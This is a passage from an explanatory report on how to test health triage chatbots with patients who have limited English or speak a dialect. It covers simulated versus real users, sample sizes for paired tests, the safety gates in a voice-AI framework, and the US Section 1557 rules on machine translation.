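| US, standard English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

To calculate the gap, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute differences between real and simulated success. Some of the gap is an artefact of using only five simulated runs, because they put a task in the hardest level if the agent failed all five, even though it might have succeeded in a sixth. This should affect every group about equally, so it doesn't explain why the simulation fitted some groups worse than others.

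The simulated customer was the same for every group, and the researchers didn't tell it to use a dialect. Their results show that a generic simulated user is a poor substitute for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. A simulator told to write like them might do better or produce a caricature.

Simulated customers were also too easy to deal with. They used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real people. Real users were responsible for 62.2% of their failed conversations, and simulated users for 40.0%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators were too cooperative and uniform in style, which raised agents' success rates above those with people. In a triage test, a simulated patient like this would make the chatbot's follow-up questions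 look more effective than they are.

This comparison is harder to make with patients because their conversations are private. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares model-generated patients with actors. Other researchers rely on ratings, as in *VeriSim* (2026), where evaluators score whether a simulated patient used authentic patient language. Many studies have a language model do the rating, although *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites evidence that such ratings can contradict experts' judgments.

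None of these studies compared simulated patients who have limited English with real ones. A simulator can still help a developer find faults cheaply. If a chatbot keeps repeating a difficult question after a simulated patient says "I don't understand", the developer has found a real fault. Good results with simulated patients are much less informative, because the chatbot may still fail with real ones.

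### Recruiting people

Only a test with people shows whether they understand a chatbot's advice and choose the right care. The study by Bean and colleagues is a useful model, except that its participants could copy words from the English scenarios. Participants with limited English should get the scenario in their first language or as pictures, so that they have to find the English words themselves.

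Researchers can't randomly assign English proficiency, but they can randomly assign people with limited English to write to the chatbot in English or in their first language. This would measure how much patients lose by having to use English. The small bilingual role-play study compared conversations in two languages, but everyone used English first, so the effect of language was mixed with the effect of order. Randomizing the order would have avoided this.

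Records from chatbots already in use can add evidence, though they may measure something other than how well the chatbot understands patients. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* describes automated calls offering a bowel cancer test, in which 18.2% of Spanish-speaking patients and 7.1% of English-speaking patients accepted the test. This is encouraging evidence that Spanish speakers will use such a system, but it doesn't show whether the system would understand a Spanish speaker who reported blood in her stool.

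### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of emergencies described in standard English. When researchers reword the messages, 10% of all cases change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The net loss is 6 points, and accuracy falls to 84%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of pairs they need is:

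n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² ÷ d²

Here *p* is the share of pairs in which the result changed in either direction, 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, and *d* is the net loss, 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

To see where the formula comes from, score each pair +1 if rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the net loss. The other parts of the formula describe how far that average could stray by chance:

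- √p is the standard deviation of the scores if rewording causes no net loss. An average based on *n* pairs has a standard error of √p ÷ √n.
- 1.96 is the number of standard errors from zero that the average must reach to be significant at the 5% level.
- √(p − d²) is the standard deviation if the loss is real. It is slightly smaller because the scores then vary around *d* instead of zero.
- 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.
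- Dividing by d² makes small losses expensive to detect. Halving the loss to 3 points, with *p* unchanged, raises the requirement to about 1,200 pairs.

With the numbers filled in:

n = (1.96 × 0.374 + 0.84 × 0.369)² ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 303

Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases needed. If the researchers gave standard messages about one set of cases and reworded messages about another, they would need about 490 cases in each set to detect the same fall from 90% to 84%. Studies that compare fluent participants with limited-English participants need these larger samples.

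If researchers want to measure missed emergencies, all 303 pairs must also be emergency cases. In a benchmark where one case in ten is an emergency, they would need about 3,000 pairs. They can't reach 303 by running a few emergencies many times. The ChatGPT Health test had 64 responses to clear emergencies but only four vignettes, so it gave a good estimate for those four but a poor one for emergencies in general.

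### Repeated runs

A chatbot's answers to the same message vary, so researchers have to send each version several times. If the standard message gets ten right answers in ten runs and the reworded one gets two, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out across many cases, so they don't create a net loss, but they make a real one harder to detect. If chance raised *p* from 0.14 to 0.24 and the net loss stayed at 6 points, the researchers would need about 520 pairs instead of 303. Averaging several runs of each message removes much of this extra variation.

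A simulated patient's answers also change from run to run, which adds variation to the results. When Seshadri and colleagues repeated the full set of shopping tasks three times, success rates had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on which model played the customer. Switching that model while keeping the same agent changed the average success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A researcher who used one simulator for standard English and another for limited English could mistake a difference between the simulators for an effect of language.

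### When a test finds no difference

If the researchers tested only 50 pairs, and five changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the loss would again be 6 points. But it wouldn't be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 16. A test of this size would detect a true 6-point loss only about one time in five.

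To rule out a difference of 3 points or more, researchers need the whole confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. If 14% of pairs change and there is no true net difference, they need about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of that result. An interval from −1 to +1 would take about 5,400 pairs. Ruling out a difference of 3 points or more takes several times as much data as detecting a 6-point loss.

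Even a convincing result applies only to the conditions tested, including whether the messages state the patient's location.

### A proposal for voice systems

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, published in October, proposes a way to decide whether a voice system is safe enough to use. It divides the evidence into six domains:

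1. Recognising speech that matters clinically
2. Preserving the meaning the patient intended
3. Fitting the advice to local medical care
4. Recognising danger and passing the patient to a person who can actually help
5. Giving spoken advice that the patient understands and can act on
6. Governance, which applies to all the others

Before testing, the developer specifies what the system is for and which failures are critical, with clinicians judging those failures. The system then has to pass "safety gates", minimum requirements that good results elsewhere can't offset. Hussein gives the hypothetical example of a system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. It does well on average but misses a warning sign, and that failure could be enough to stop its use.

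The gates matter because warning signs are rare. A system that handled 190 routine calls correctly but missed the warning signs in four of ten other calls would still score 98% overall.

However, a gate is reliable only if the test includes enough cases. If the gate allows no missed warning signs, a system that misses 10% of them would pass a test with ten warning signs about 35% of the time. With 50 warning signs, it would pass less than 1% of the time. A developer could make the gate easier to pass by using fewer cases, unless the rules also set a minimum number. Hussein deliberately proposes no universal thresholds and describes the framework as an untested concept.

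*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (2026) reports a two-hour focus group with seven Turkish-speaking adults in the UK, who discussed their experiences of eye care and listened to a recorded call from a voice system called Dora. Their comments will inform the Turkish version of Dora before a multilingual trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A group of seven can identify confusing questions, but the trial will need far more participants to measure how often the system misses a complication.

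### Too many groups to test?

A developer could fairly object that nobody can test every language, dialect, accent and speech impairment. Ten languages, typed and spoken, make 20 groups. At about 300 emergencies per group, that is 6,000 pairs before counting dialects or impairments, and a new version of the model might require another round. If the chatbot treated every group equally well and each group were tested at the 5% level, there would still be about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

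Ranking chatbots by risk greatly reduces the testing needed. A chatbot that books appointments needs less testing than one that tells people whether to call an ambulance. For a triage chatbot, a hospital could begin with the languages most common among its own patients and with groups for which earlier tests found problems. This order would always put small groups last, so the hospital could offer them a human interpreter or nurse until it has evidence that the chatbot works for them.

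Developers can also test the worst case first. If a voice chatbot fails with severely slurred speech, one small test has revealed an important problem. But passing would not show that the chatbot works for everyone else, because language differences don't form a single scale of difficulty. A system trained on dysarthric speech may still fail with a Nigerian accent, and testing it with either kind of speech would not reveal a problem with romanised Punjabi.

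Matched pairs and simulated patients can screen many groups cheaply, which leaves more money for tests with real people where the screening finds a problem. This works only if the screening finds most of the problems, so researchers should also recruit people from a few groups that passed the screening. The objection is a good reason not to demand equal testing for every group, but it doesn't justify testing only standard English.

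### Who requires testing

No US federal rule appears to require a hospital to test a chatbot separately for patients with limited English. The closest is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule on 26 April 2024, and it took effect in stages from 5 July, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*.

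The rule restricts machine translation. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which gives the text as of 20 July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

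Medical advice will usually meet at least one of these conditions. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS based the requirement partly on studies that found unacceptable error rates in health settings. Those studies predate current models.

The requirement suits documents better than chatbots, because a translator can review a discharge leaflet before a patient sees it but can't review every reply in a live conversation without slowing it badly. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers a chatbot that writes its answer directly in Spanish, since there may be no English original to translate. When the rule requires interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, so it can't simply use a chatbot instead.

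As issued in 2024, the rule also requires reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patient care. A hospital might test a chatbot by language to meet this duty, but the rule doesn't require such a test or specify a sample size. The ban on disability discrimination may protect patients with speech impairments.

In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access for people with limited English. The Justice Department later withdrew its guidance on the subject. But an executive order can't repeal a regulation, and the requirement for human review was still in the July 2026 text. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, explains in a December 2025 update that Section 1557 and the HHS rules under the Civil Rights Act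 also prohibit unintentional discrimination. A hospital could therefore be at legal risk if its chatbot worked less well for patients with limited English, even if nobody intended it.

It also seems that, as of 2026, no regulator or accrediting body requires separate tests by dialect, accent or speech impairment. A hospital that wants these results before it buys a chatbot will probably have to request them in the contract or run the tests itself.
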